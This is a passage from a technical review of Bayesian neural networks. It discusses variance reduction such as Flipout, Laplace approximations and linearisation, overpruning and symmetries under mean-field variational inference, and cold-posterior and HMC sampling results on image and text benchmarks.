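Flipout, introduced by Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, also works for convolutional and recurrent networks. It reuses one noise matrix for the whole batch but changes its signs for each example:

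1. Draw one noise matrix $\widehat{\Delta}$ for the layer.
2. For each example, draw a random sign $s_i = \pm1$ for every input and $r_j = \pm1$ for every output.
3. Set the noise in the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ to $s_i r_j\widehat{\Delta}_{ij}$.

Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so flipping its signs doesn't change its distribution, and each example's gradient has the correct average. The layer flips the signs of the inputs, multiplies them by the shared noise matrix, flips the signs of the results and adds the output of the mean weights, so it doesn't have to build a separate matrix for each example. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of one, so a training step takes about twice as long.

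Wen and colleagues split the covariance $C$ into a part due to the signs and a part due to the shared matrix $\widehat{\Delta}$. Flipout removes only the part due to the signs, but this was by far the larger part in all the networks they measured. They tested a fully connected network, a deep convolutional network and a recurrent language model, at batch sizes $B$ from 1 to about 8,000. With one shared draw, the gradient variance stopped falling at a batch size somewhere between 100 and 1,000, while with Flipout it kept falling in proportion to $1/B$ over the whole range.

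### Whether quieter gradients improve the fit

Less gradient noise made training faster. Wen and colleagues used Bayes by Backprop to train two small networks on MNIST in batches of 8,192, and Flipout needed about a third as many steps as shared noise. Each Flipout step takes twice as long, so the speed-up in training time was about 1.5 times. The networks generalised equally well with either method.

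Flipout made little difference to accuracy at small batch sizes. Wen and colleagues trained a character-level language model in batches of 32, adding noise to each recurrent weight with a standard deviation equal to the weight's size. The test loss was 1.230 bits per character with shared noise and 1.227 with Flipout, compared with 1.423 without any regularisation. So even very large weight noise can improve test predictions, at least when it affects only the recurrent weights and the network would otherwise overfit.

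Both groups also weakened the KL term. Wen and colleagues divided it by 10 in the MNIST runs to get higher accuracy. Kingma and colleagues divided it by 3 in one version of their method and reported that this "seems to prevent underfitting". Their KL term comes from a prior that is uniform in the logarithm of each weight's size, so it acts differently from the KL term of the usual Gaussian prior. Neither group should have needed to change the objective if gradient noise had been the only problem.

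### How noise passes through a layer

The variance formula in the local reparameterisation trick also shows how much noise a layer adds to its outputs. If a unit has 512 inputs of size 1 and every weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the unit's sum has a variance of $512\times0.1^2 \approx 5.1$. A standard initialisation for ReLU networks gives the mean weights a variance of $2/512$, so the signal, the part of the sum that comes from the mean weights, has a variance of only 2.

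This calculation helps to explain the IVON runs in which the starting variance decided whether a ResNet-20 learned anything. The units in that network's widest convolutional layers have 576 inputs each. If the inputs have size 1 and the mean weights have their usual starting size, the noise compares with the signal as follows:

| Starting $\sigma$ | Noise variance | Noise variance relative to the signal | Test accuracy after training |
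|---|---|---|---|
| 0.129 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 9.9% |
| 0.062 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 82.8% |
| 0.020 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 91.7% |
| 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 92.7% |

Training failed when the noise was several times larger than the signal, and accuracy dropped noticeably when the two were about equal. We can't tell from this pattern which effect of the noise was responsible, because a larger $\sigma$ both makes the gradients noisier and raises the expected loss.

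Depth makes the problem worse. If every layer of a purely linear network without skip connections adds noise with a tenth of the signal's variance, the correlation between the outputs of two weight draws falls by a factor of 1.1 per layer, to about 0.15 after 20 layers. ReLU activations and skip connections slow this loss, but noise that is small in one layer can still dominate the output of a deep network.

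Enlarging a layer's mean weights raises its signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling them quadruples the variance of the signal and leaves the variance of the layer's own noise unchanged. But the KL term penalises large means, so weight noise and the pull of the prior are not independent causes of underfitting.

### Replacing samples with computed averages

Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, removed the gradient noise due to random weights altogether. Instead of drawing weights, their method calculates how the mean and covariance of the units' values change from layer to layer. Leaving out the biases, the variance of the sum $b_j$ that enters unit $j$ is

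$$\mathrm{Var}(b_j) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[a_i^2]\,\sigma_{ij}^2 + \sum_{i,k}\mu_{ij}\,\mu_{kj}\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,a_k).$$

The first term is the noise from this layer's weights, and the second is noise from earlier layers passed on through the mean weights. A sum over many inputs is roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so its mean and variance are enough to calculate the mean output of a ReLU unit exactly and the covariances between units approximately. Repeating this for each layer gives the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the network's output. In a small network with two hidden layers, the calculated distributions agreed very closely with those from 20,000 weight draws.

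For regression with a fixed noise variance $\sigma_y^2$, the expected log-likelihood of a target $y$ is then

$$-\frac12\left[\log(2\pi\sigma_y^2) + \frac{(y-m)^2 + v}{\sigma_y^2}\right].$$

The term $v/(2\sigma_y^2)$ is the extra loss due to random weights, and it remains even though the method samples nothing. The method therefore tests the effect of removing gradient noise while keeping this extra loss.

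Wu and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling, using ten weight draws per step, on nine regression data sets. Most of the networks had one hidden layer of 50 units. Both methods used the same mean-field family and fitted the prior variances automatically. The table gives the average test log-likelihood per example, where higher is better:

| Data set | Ten draws | Computed averages | Gain |
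|---|---|---|---|
| Naval propulsion | 5.94 | 6.29 | 0.35 |
| Yacht | −0.68 | −0.47 | 0.21 |
| Boston housing | −2.46 | −2.41 | 0.05 |
| Energy | −1.03 | −1.01 | 0.02 |
| Protein | −2.87 | −2.85 | 0.02 |
| Wine | −0.92 | −0.90 | 0.02 |
| Concrete | −3.07 | −3.06 | 0.01 |
| Power plant | −2.80 | −2.80 | 0.00 |
| Robot arm | 1.14 | 1.13 | −0.01 |

Removing the sampling improved the log-likelihood substantially on two data sets and by at most 0.05 on the other seven. Letting the likelihood's noise variance $\sigma_y^2$ depend on the input improved it by more on every data set, and by 1.08 on the energy data.

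These networks are much smaller than the image classifiers that underfitted, and using ten draws removes most of the gradient noise of a single draw. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a large effect of gradient noise in deep networks trained with one draw per step. Testing the full method at that scale would be difficult because its computation grows with the cube of the layer width. A faster version that ignores covariances between units takes about as long as a single weight draw, and it kept most of the gain.

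### Adding noise to a network that already fits

The Laplace approximation adds a distribution over the weights only after ordinary training has finished, so noisy gradients cannot be the reason for poor predictions.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, drew weights from a Laplace approximation and used them in two ways. They ran the actual network with each draw, and they also ran a linearised version of it,

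$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w) = f(x,\hat w) + J(x)\,(w-\hat w),$$

where $\hat w$ are the trained weights and $J(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at $\hat w$. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, made the same comparison with a more exact covariance. These are the test accuracies (Fashion-MNIST contains small photographs of clothing in ten classes):

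| Study | Data | Trained weights | Laplace, actual network | Laplace, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immer and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 91.4% | 84.4% | 92.3% |
| Immer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 80.9% | 21.7% | 81.4% |
| Roy and colleagues | MNIST | 98.8% | 15.7% | 93.0% |
| Roy and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 9.8% | 86.2% |
| Roy and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 71.7% | 86.3% |

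Weight noise alone can thus make an accurate network predict badly. The linearised predictions of Immer and colleagues matched or beat those of the trained network, while those of Roy and colleagues did worse. One likely reason is that Immer and colleagues tuned the prior variance separately for each method, whereas Roy and colleagues tuned it for the sampled network and reused it for the linearised one.

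The sampled networks also failed in different ways. On Fashion-MNIST, the sampled network of Immer and colleagues was mostly underconfident. Its calibration error was 0.41, and because its accuracy was 84%, overconfidence could account for at most 0.16 of that error. On MNIST, the sampled network of Roy and colleagues was overconfident, with an average confidence of 59% and an accuracy of only 16%. Its negative log-likelihood was 3.67, worse than the 2.30 of uniform guessing.

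### Why linearising the network helps

A Laplace approximation keeps the full prior variance in every direction along which the training loss is flat. Large networks have many such directions.

In the linearised model, this does no harm on the training data, because moving along a completely flat direction leaves the training predictions unchanged. In the actual network, this holds only for small steps. Roy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one hidden ReLU unit and two weights. For positive weights and inputs, its output is $w_1w_2x$, so the data can determine only the product of the weights. Suppose the trained weights are both 1. A step to $(2, 0)$ follows the flat direction and leaves the linearised output at $x$, but the actual network's output falls to zero.

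When the noise is wide, the true extra loss can be far larger than the formula $\frac12\sum_j\sigma_j^2h_j$ predicts. In this example, a step of $t$ in one weight and $-t$ in the other changes the product to $1-t^2$, so the squared error grows as $t^4$ even though the curvature in that direction is zero at the trained weights.

Roy and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. On a small regression problem, they separated the noise in flat directions from the rest and found that the flat directions caused the excess spread near the training data. In a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, they calculated the curvature from varying numbers of training images. With fewer images, more directions were flat and the sampled networks had lower training accuracy. This second test isolates the effect of flat directions less well, because using fewer images also lowers the curvature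 in the directions that the data still constrain.

They also devised a sampler that avoids the flat directions. It starts at the trained weights and takes small random steps along only the most strongly curved directions, recalculating the curvature after each step. With the actual network, it reached 98.6% on MNIST, 90.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 88.9% on CIFAR-10, much closer to the trained weights' accuracy than ordinary Laplace samples came. This method adds no noise in most directions in weight space, so the improvement may come as much from less noise as from following the curved shape of the posterior.

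The exact posterior may not cause this damage. Immer and colleagues fitted a two-parameter classifier to data that switch from class 0 to class 1 as the input increases. Nearly exact samples from the posterior all had a positive slope. The Laplace approximation is symmetric, so it also included negative slopes, which predict the classes in the wrong order. An earlier variant of the method, from Ritter and colleagues, includes an extra approximation that can narrow the distribution. With this variant, the network in the CIFAR-10 experiment reached 80.8% without linearisation.

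Mean-field training is less vulnerable to this noise than a Laplace approximation because it takes the noise into account while it fits the means and variances. Immer and colleagues compared the two on eight small classification data sets, using networks with two hidden layers. Mean-field had a lower test negative log-likelihood than the sampled Laplace approximation on all eight, but it was still worse than the trained weights alone on seven and equal on one. On a set of handwritten digits, the test negative log-likelihood was 0.094 for the trained weights, 0.219 for mean-field and 0.875 for sampled Laplace. Adapting to the noise therefore avoided much of the damage, and the KL term may also have contributed to the remaining gap.

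### What the usual training measures change

At first, starting with small variances gives the means less noisy gradients and keeps the expected loss close to the loss at the means. It does not change the ELBO, so the variances can still grow later. Methods that make only a few multipliers random, such as the one by Dusenberry and colleagues, reduce the noise permanently.

KL warm-up multiplies the KL term by a number that rises from 0 to 1 early in training. Until this multiplier reaches 1, the objective is that of a tempered posterior with $T$ below 1. Warm-up keeps the KL term from widening the weight distributions before the means have learned anything useful, and meanwhile the likelihood can narrow them. It does not reduce the gradient noise from a given $\sigma$. Once the multiplier reaches 1, the best $q$ is the same as without warm-up.

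Starting from trained weights gives good means, but the Laplace results show that these help little if the variance around them is large. It therefore makes sense to combine trained weights with small initial variances, although neither measure prevented the collapse in Coker and colleagues' wide networks.

Kingma and colleagues set a stricter limit, capping each weight's standard deviation at the size of its mean. They had found that very noisy weights could get stuck because their gradients became too unreliable to move them out again. Gradient noise can therefore harm the final fit as well as slow training. The cap limits both effects throughout training, but it suits their log-uniform prior better than a Gaussian one. With a Gaussian prior, even an unused weight could not return to the prior, so the cap would force a KL term of at least 0.35 nats on every weight. For the 36.5 million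 weights of the Wide ResNet, that amounts to about 12.7 million nats, over a hundred times what a perfect fit to CIFAR-10 could gain.

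## Inspecting trained networks: unused units and symmetries

With a Gaussian prior, an unused weight's approximate posterior can return to the prior, where it adds nothing to the KL term. Trippe and Turner found in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* that mean-field training can switch off most of a network's hidden units for this reason.

A network with one layer of 50 tanh units was fitted to Boston Housing, a set of 506 house-price records with 13 inputs each. After training, 39 units had output weights (the weights that carry a unit's value to the prediction) confidently close to zero, and all their incoming weights had the prior's distribution, so only 11 units still affected the predictions.

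All the variances started very small. While the ELBO rose throughout training, the averaged predictions improved at first and then got slightly worse on both the training and the test data. The decline on the training data shows that the network was underfitting.

### Why switching a unit off raises the ELBO

Suppose there are $n = 500$ training examples, the noise variance $\sigma_y^2$ is 0.1, and a unit's squared activation averages about 1. The training loss then has a curvature of $n/\sigma_y^2$ along the unit's output weight, so the earlier formula for the best noise variance gives

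$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/s^2 + n/\sigma_y^2}.$$

With a mean of zero and a prior variance $s^2$ of 1, the output weight has a standard deviation of 0.014. Its KL term is 3.8 nats, and the remaining noise lowers the log-likelihood by another 0.5. The unit's 13 incoming weights and its bias then have no effect on the predictions, so their distributions can return to the prior, which reduces their KL terms to zero. If the unit stayed active and those 14 distributions each had to be a tenth as wide as the prior, their KL terms would total 25 nats. Keeping the unit active therefore improves the objective only if it improves the fit by more than about 20 nats.

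Trippe and Turner also explain this in terms of the exact posterior. When an output weight is exactly zero, the data carry no information about the weights that feed the unit, so their exact posterior equals the prior. A mean-field $q$ can match this part of the posterior well because the weights there are independent. Variational inference favours regions that $q$ can match, even if other regions fit the data better.

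The formula also shows why very wide networks behave differently. If the prior variance is $1/M$ for $M$ hidden units, as in the theorems of Coker and colleagues, then with 50,000 units the best variance for an unused output weight is 91% of the prior's. The output weights stay wide instead of shrinking to zero, and the predictions keep most of the prior's spread. Under that scaling, overpruning occurs when $M$ is well below $n/\sigma_y^2$, the same width at which the variance starts to return to the prior's in linear networks. (In those networks, at most one unit stays active at any width.)

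Trippe and Turner first suspected that the optimiser was causing units to switch off, since the objective has many local optima and the gradients are noisy. To check, they drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior and used the network to generate 5, 25 or 100 noisy data points. They then started mean-field training with the means at the true weights and small variances. Many units still switched off as the variances grew, although fewer did with more data. The sampled functions became a few flat steps, one for each remaining tanh unit.

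This control rules out a wrong prior, a wrong likelihood and a bad starting point. The mean-field objective is therefore the most likely cause, although the optimiser may have missed a better optimum. The control also reveals a second error, since the fitted posterior was confident that most output weights were zero. With only five data points, the exact posterior should be very uncertain about them.

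### Learned variances compared with fixed ones

A network whose weights all have the same fixed amount of noise cannot make an output weight precise while leaving the incoming weights wide. Trippe and Turner compared this fixed weight noise with learned variances on six regression data sets, again with 50 tanh units. They also tried a Gaussian with full covariance within each layer. The table gives the average test log-likelihood per example, where higher is better:

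| Data set | MAP | Learned variances | Fixed variances | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.68 | −2.62 | −2.54 | −2.89 |
| Concrete | −4.29 | −3.00 | −3.07 | −3.24 |
| Energy | −0.76 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −1.16 |
| Power plant | −2.78 | −2.79 | −2.78 | −2.83 |
| Wine | −1.01 | −0.97 | −0.95 | −0.98 |
| Yacht | −1.14 | −1.00 | −0.70 | −2.26 |

Fixed noise did clearly better on the yacht dataset, and learned variances did somewhat better on concrete. On the other four datasets, the difference was no larger than its standard error. The advantage of fixed noise is less general than we would expect from the overpruning explanation. Part of that advantage may come from tuning, because Trippe and Turner chose the amount of fixed noise by its performance on held-out data, whereas the ELBO determined the learned variances.

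Learning the variances also gave better predictions than the MAP estimate on five of the six data sets. So a network with units switched off can fit the training data less well but predict better than a deterministic one, at least on small data sets where the deterministic network overfits.

Full covariance was the most flexible of the three families and had the worst results on every dataset, although the gap was small on wine. But Trippe and Turner could not use the local reparameterisation trick with it, so noisier gradients may explain its poor results.

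### Weight settings that compute the same function

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, traced the mean-field problem to different weight settings that give identical predictions. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves a network's function unchanged. So does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. The exact posterior therefore has many equivalent peaks and long ridges, and a single mean-field Gaussian cannot cover them.

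To measure the effect, Kurle and colleagues compare two approximations. The first is an ordinary mean-field $q$. The second, $q_{\text{sym}}$, is the prior multiplied by a likelihood factor that they average over all the changes that leave predictions alone. Under conditions that hold for swaps and for straight ridges, both have the same expected log-likelihood, and

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q_{\text{sym}}) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,q_{\text{sym}}).$$

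This difference, called the invariance gap, affects training because it varies with $q$. It falls to zero when $q$ equals the prior, so maximising the ordinary ELBO favours distributions near the prior.

The worked example is a linear model with a single repeated input, whose prediction is the average of $K$ weights. Each weight has a prior variance of $K$, so the prediction has a prior variance of 1 for every $K$. The data are ten observations, all equal to 1, with a noise variance of 0.059. They constrain only the average of the weights, leaving $K-1$ directions in weight space unconstrained.

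The exact posterior variance of the prediction is 0.0058, or 1/172 of the prior's. A mean-field $q$ with equal variances is a sphere, so to match this it must be equally narrow in the free directions, which adds 2.1 nats for each. The formulas of Kurle and colleagues give these values:

| Weights | Gap if the predictive variance is exact | Gap at the best mean-field $q$ | Predictive variance at the best mean-field $q$ |
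|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 nats | 1.7 nats | 0.012 |
| 10 | 19 nats | 8.8 nats | 0.055 |
| 100 | 206 nats | 18 nats | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 2,074 nats | 5.9 nats | 0.85 |

Ten observations can improve the expected log-likelihood by at most 171 nats over the prior. With 84 or more weights, the gap alone exceeds that gain, so the distribution with the right predictions cannot have the highest ELBO. This is the excess variance that Odgers and colleagues found in linear regression, expressed in nats.

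Kurle and colleagues' formula for the best mean-field parameters incorrectly implies that the predicted mean also shrinks to zero as $K$ grows. As shown earlier, mean-field gets the mean right in linear regression, so only the variance returns to its prior value.

Kurle and colleagues analyze neural networks but report no experiments on them. They show that moving a unit's incoming weights at right angles to the values it receives for one network input leaves the unit's value for that input unchanged, but usually changes it for other inputs. In a layer that receives 512 values, there may be no direction that leaves a unit's value unchanged for all 50,000 training images, though many directions may change it only slightly. They suggest averaging over the network's inputs, but had not found an efficient way to compute the gap in a layered network.

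### Reordering the hidden units

Swapping units is easier to study because it leaves the function unchanged at every input. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) tested its effect in trained networks in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*. Their smallest network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$, and the data come from $\alpha|x|$. The solutions $(\alpha,-\alpha)$ and $(-\alpha,\alpha)$ fit equally well. For small $\alpha$, the posterior's two peaks are close together, and the mean-field Gaussian settled between them, near zero weights, where the network's output is also zero.

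As a remedy, Gelberg and colleagues trained a $q$ averaged over all orderings of the hidden units. This changes the KL term but not the predictions, since reordered weights compute the same function. On the two-weight problem with $\alpha = 0.2$, the mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.12, but it varied between runs by more than this difference. On MNIST, the accuracy of networks with one hidden layer rose from 88.38% to 88.41% with 5 hidden units and from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30.

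The benefit grew with width but remained tiny. Gelberg and colleagues also prove that the nearest equivalent peak gets closer, relative to the size of the weights, as a network widens. Their bound is proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs divided by the logarithm of the width. For MNIST that sum is 794, so the theorem is of little use at any practical width. They could not test much larger networks well because their estimate of the new KL term became too noisy.

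Reordering probably matters little in image classifiers, because the gap it causes cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of equivalent orderings. For a ResNet-20 with layers of 16, 32 and 64 channels, this is at most about 1,300 nats, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 budget. Continuous ridges can matter far more, because each free direction that $q$ narrows adds to the KL term, and a large network can have hundreds of thousands of these directions.

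### Whether depth makes correlations unnecessary

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (*Liberty or Depth*, 2020) argue that the mean-field approximation restricts deep networks very little. Multiplying three mean-field weight matrices gives a product whose entries can all be correlated, so independent weights in several layers can have the same effect as correlated weights in one. They also prove that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate any posterior predictive distribution arbitrarily closely if it is wide enough. The first layer supplies random numbers, and nearly noiseless later weights turn these into the required distribution.

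This result is consistent with the collapse theorems, because it shows that a good mean-field distribution exists, while the theorems concern the distribution with the highest ELBO. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their construction may have a very low ELBO, because it needs a very wide network and very precise weights.

Their experiments test whether posteriors need correlations in practice. They ran a long Markov chain on networks of about 1,000 weights that separated two crescent-shaped classes, then fitted both a full-covariance and an independent Gaussian to samples around one peak. The independent Gaussian was much worse in shallow networks, but the difference shrank rapidly with depth. However, the deeper networks were also narrower because the number of weights stayed fixed. A network with one hidden layer would have had over 200 units, and one with ten hidden layers about 10 units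 per layer, so the smaller width may explain part of the improvement.

For large networks, Farquhar and colleagues collected ImageNet results from other studies. Two variational methods on a ResNet-18 reached 67.4% accuracy with independent weights and 66.4% with correlated ones. The other comparisons used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during stochastic gradient training. On a ResNet-152, independent weights were more accurate (80.0% against 79.1%), but correlated weights had a lower negative log-likelihood (0.82 against 0.86) and about half the calibration error (0.028 against 0.057).

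SWAG is weak evidence about underfitting because it does not maximise an ELBO, so no KL term pushes its variances towards the prior. Its results suggest that independent noise of a suitable size does little harm to accuracy, but they do not show that maximising the ELBO would produce noise of that size.

### Noise along the directions that the data leave free

If free directions are the problem, a natural remedy is a $q$ that can stay wide in those directions and narrow in the others. Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, built one with only two standard deviations, one for each group. A draw of the weights works as follows:

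1. Draw a standard normal vector $\varepsilon$ with one entry per weight.
2. Find the closest vector to $\varepsilon$ that leaves the loss on every training example unchanged, to a first approximation. Call it $\varepsilon_{\text{free}}$.
3. Call the remainder $\varepsilon_{\text{data}} = \varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{free}}$.
4. Set $w = \mu + \sigma_{\text{free}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{free}} + \sigma_{\text{data}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{data}}$.

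Step 2 would normally need a pass through all the data, and the free directions change whenever $\mu$ does. Fadel and colleagues therefore use one batch at a time, keep part of the previous vector, and mix in new noise. Each training step still takes about ten extra backward passes.

They also set the prior's standard deviation equal to $\sigma_{\text{free}}$, so noise in the free directions adds nothing to the KL term. Their small ResNet has 272,378 weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at least 222,378 directions are free. Narrowing only the remaining 50,000 directions to a tenth of the prior's width would add about 90,000 nats, which is within the CIFAR-10 budget. Narrowing every weight in a mean-field $q$ by the same factor would add about 490,000 nats.

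Fadel and colleagues compared the method with deterministic training and with IVON. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Imagenette is a ten-class part of ImageNet on which they trained a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights:

| Data | Accuracy: MAP | IVON | VIKING | Negative log-likelihood: MAP | IVON | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
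| Fashion-MNIST | 88.3% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 0.410 | 0.335 | 0.332 |
| SVHN | 94.7% | 94.3% | 96.0% | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.177 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 83.5% | 87.7% | 0.536 | 0.817 | 0.407 |
| Imagenette | 85.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 0.481 | 0.656 | 0.403 |

VIKING was the most accurate of the three on all five data sets. IVON was underconfident on CIFAR-10, with an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 84%, while VIKING's confidence of 89% was close to its accuracy.

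The methods also differed in temperature, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise's shape. Fadel and colleagues found that the KL term often dominated training, especially in larger networks, and multiplied it by $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$ for the first four data sets and by $10^{-7}$ for Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, this means $T = 10^{-6}$ if the log-likelihood is a sum over the training set, or about 0.05 if it is an average. They ran IVON at $T = 1$ for the first four data sets. A mean-field run with the same reduced KL term would be a fairer comparison, but they do not report one.

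The CIFAR-10 baselines also look inconsistent. A last-layer Laplace approximation reached 89.4% accuracy, better than VIKING and seven points above the MAP network. Adding noise to the last layer of a trained network should hardly change its accuracy, so the two baselines probably came from different training runs.

### From 50 units to millions of weights

Overpruning is easy to explain in a network with one hidden layer and one output, because each unit has many incoming weights and only one outgoing weight. A unit in the middle of a deep network may have 500 incoming and 500 outgoing weights. By the earlier figures, pinning the outgoing weights near zero would add about 1,900 nats, while releasing the incoming weights would remove only about 900.

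But outgoing weights that lead to switched-off units don't need to be pinned. If only a fifth of the next layer were active, as in the Boston Housing network, pinning the 100 outgoing weights that lead to active units would add about 380 nats, and switching the unit off would again be favorable. Overpruning in one layer could therefore make overpruning more likely in the layer before it. Whether this happens depends on how narrow the active weights are, which can't be determined from small networks.

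Blundell and colleagues removed 98% of the weights from an MNIST network trained with Bayes by Backprop, and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%. Trippe and Turner take this as a sign of overpruning. But they give no comparable figure for a deterministic network, so some of the redundancy may be unrelated to the ELBO.

IVON may avoid overpruning in practice. Fadel and colleagues found nearly identical variances for all the weights of a network trained with it on CIFAR-10. Overpruning would give output weights very small variances and incoming weights large ones, so these variances more closely resemble Trippe and Turner's fixed weight noise. Fadel and colleagues conclude that the approximation is inaccurate. The variances may be so similar because of the slow updates described earlier. If so, the best $q$ might still switch most units off. To find out, researchers would have to train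 a large network until its variances stop changing and then count the units that still affect its predictions.

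## Sampling the full posterior almost exactly

Markov chains sample the posterior without using $q$, so they can show whether the exact posterior predicts badly. Two large studies ran Markov chains on the same two kinds of network and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### SGD with added noise

Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and of a CNN-LSTM, a text network with convolutional and recurrent layers, for judging whether film reviews from IMDB are positive. Every weight had a standard normal prior. If $U(w)$ is the negative log posterior up to a constant, one step of their sampler goes as follows:

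1. Estimate the gradient $g$ of $U$ from a small batch, scaling the batch up to the size of the training set.
2. Update each weight's momentum, $r \leftarrow (1-\eta\gamma)\,r - \eta g + \sqrt{2\gamma\eta T}\,\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the friction and $\varepsilon$ is fresh standard normal noise.
3. Move the weights, $w \leftarrow w + \eta r$.

At $T=0$ the noise vanishes and the sampler becomes ordinary SGD with momentum. At higher temperatures the noise keeps the weights from settling at a peak of the posterior. With small enough steps, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its probability under the cold posterior at temperature $T$. Wenzel and colleagues shrank the step size to zero in repeated cycles and saved the weights at the end of each cycle, when the simulation is most accurate. For the ResNet-20, this produced 27 networks from 1,500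 passes through the data.

At $T=1$, the ResNet-20's averaged predictions were correct for 88.2% of the test images, compared with 92.2% for SGD. Both accuracy and negative log-likelihood improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and even at $T=0.0001$ the averaged predictions were better than SGD's. The CNN-LSTM was also worse than SGD at $T=1$, with 82.0% accuracy, and did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

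The improvement over SGD at very low temperatures is weaker evidence than the underperformance at $T=1$. At $T=0.0001$ each sample is close to a MAP estimate, so the average resembles an ensemble of deterministic networks, which usually outperforms a single one.

The deterministic ResNet-20 also used much stronger weight decay than a standard normal prior implies. By the MAP formula, its weight decay corresponds to a prior variance of about 0.01 instead of 1. This difference can't explain the whole result, because Wenzel and colleagues tried a wide range of prior variances and found the best temperature well below 1 for all of them.

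Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier successes had used a temperature below 1, in one case because of a programming mistake. Heek and Kalchbrenner got their ResNet-50 results by counting every image five times, which makes $T=0.2$. As of early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

### Was the sampler accurate?

An inaccurate sampler could also have produced the poor predictions at $T=1$. In a correct simulation (leaving aside a rescaling of the layers), the squared momentum averages $T$, and so does the product of each weight and the gradient of $U$ with respect to that weight. For the ResNet-20 at $T=1$, 98.9% of the momentum statistics fell inside their 99% intervals, and the weight-gradient product averaged 0.94. For the CNN-LSTM, the figures were 95.4% and 0.99.

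Wenzel and colleagues then tested the sampler on small networks with artificial data generated from the prior, for which $T=1$ is best by construction. The sampler's results were indeed best at $T=1$ and closely matched those of a more exact method. On the real data, the effect persisted at every batch size they tried. By extrapolation, even infinitely many samples would have lowered the ResNet-20's negative log-likelihood at $T=1$ only from 0.358 to 0.341, still worse than at colder temperatures.

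Both temperature tests measure only whether the chain moves correctly in the region it has reached. A chain that stays in one small region can therefore pass both, even if it has missed other regions that hold most of the posterior's probability.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at full scale

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, went to far greater expense to get close to the exact posterior. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which produces each sample in three stages:

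1. Draw a random momentum for every weight.
2. Follow the path that the weights take under this momentum and the gradient of $U$, in many small steps, computing each gradient on the whole training set.
3. Add up $U$ and half the squared momentum at both ends of the path. If the total has risen by $\Delta$, accept the new weights with probability $e^{-\Delta}$; if it has not risen, always accept them. After a rejection, keep the old weights as the next sample.

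The third stage corrects the errors that finite steps cause. The sampler of Wenzel and colleagues skips this correction and uses small batches, so its long-run distribution only approximates the posterior.

For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, each path took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Together, three chains of 290 samples each took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 passes for the SGD baseline. Izmailov and colleagues discarded the first 50 samples of each chain because test accuracy was still rising slowly during that period.

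To check convergence, the researchers compared the variance across all chains with the variance within a single chain. A ratio near 1 means each chain covers the same range as the others. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and for 98% on IMDB. For some weights it was very large, so the chains were in different parts of weight space even though they made similar, though not identical, predictions. One chain and the average of the other two chose the same class for 94.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

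The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation on the same network. Every method with a temperature used $T=1$, and none of the methods used data augmentation. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of 50 networks trained separately with SGD. The last column gives the average accuracy on test images with 16 kinds of artificial corruption.

| Method | Accuracy | Same class as HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
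|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Simple Langevin sampler | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Sampler of Wenzel and colleagues | 87.5% | 91.0% | 73.4% |

The near-exact posterior, sampled at the ordinary temperature with a plain Gaussian prior, did best on clean images. It also beat SGD and the deep ensemble in accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 and IMDB.

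The comparison with SGD is less favorable to HMC than it looks. Without augmentation, SGD scored almost nine points below the 92.2% in the earlier study, which is also higher than HMC's 89.6%. The networks differ slightly in design, and HMC had only 40,960 training images instead of 50,000. These results show that the exact posterior need not underperform a deterministic network given the same data, but not that it can match the best deterministic training.

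### Corrupted images

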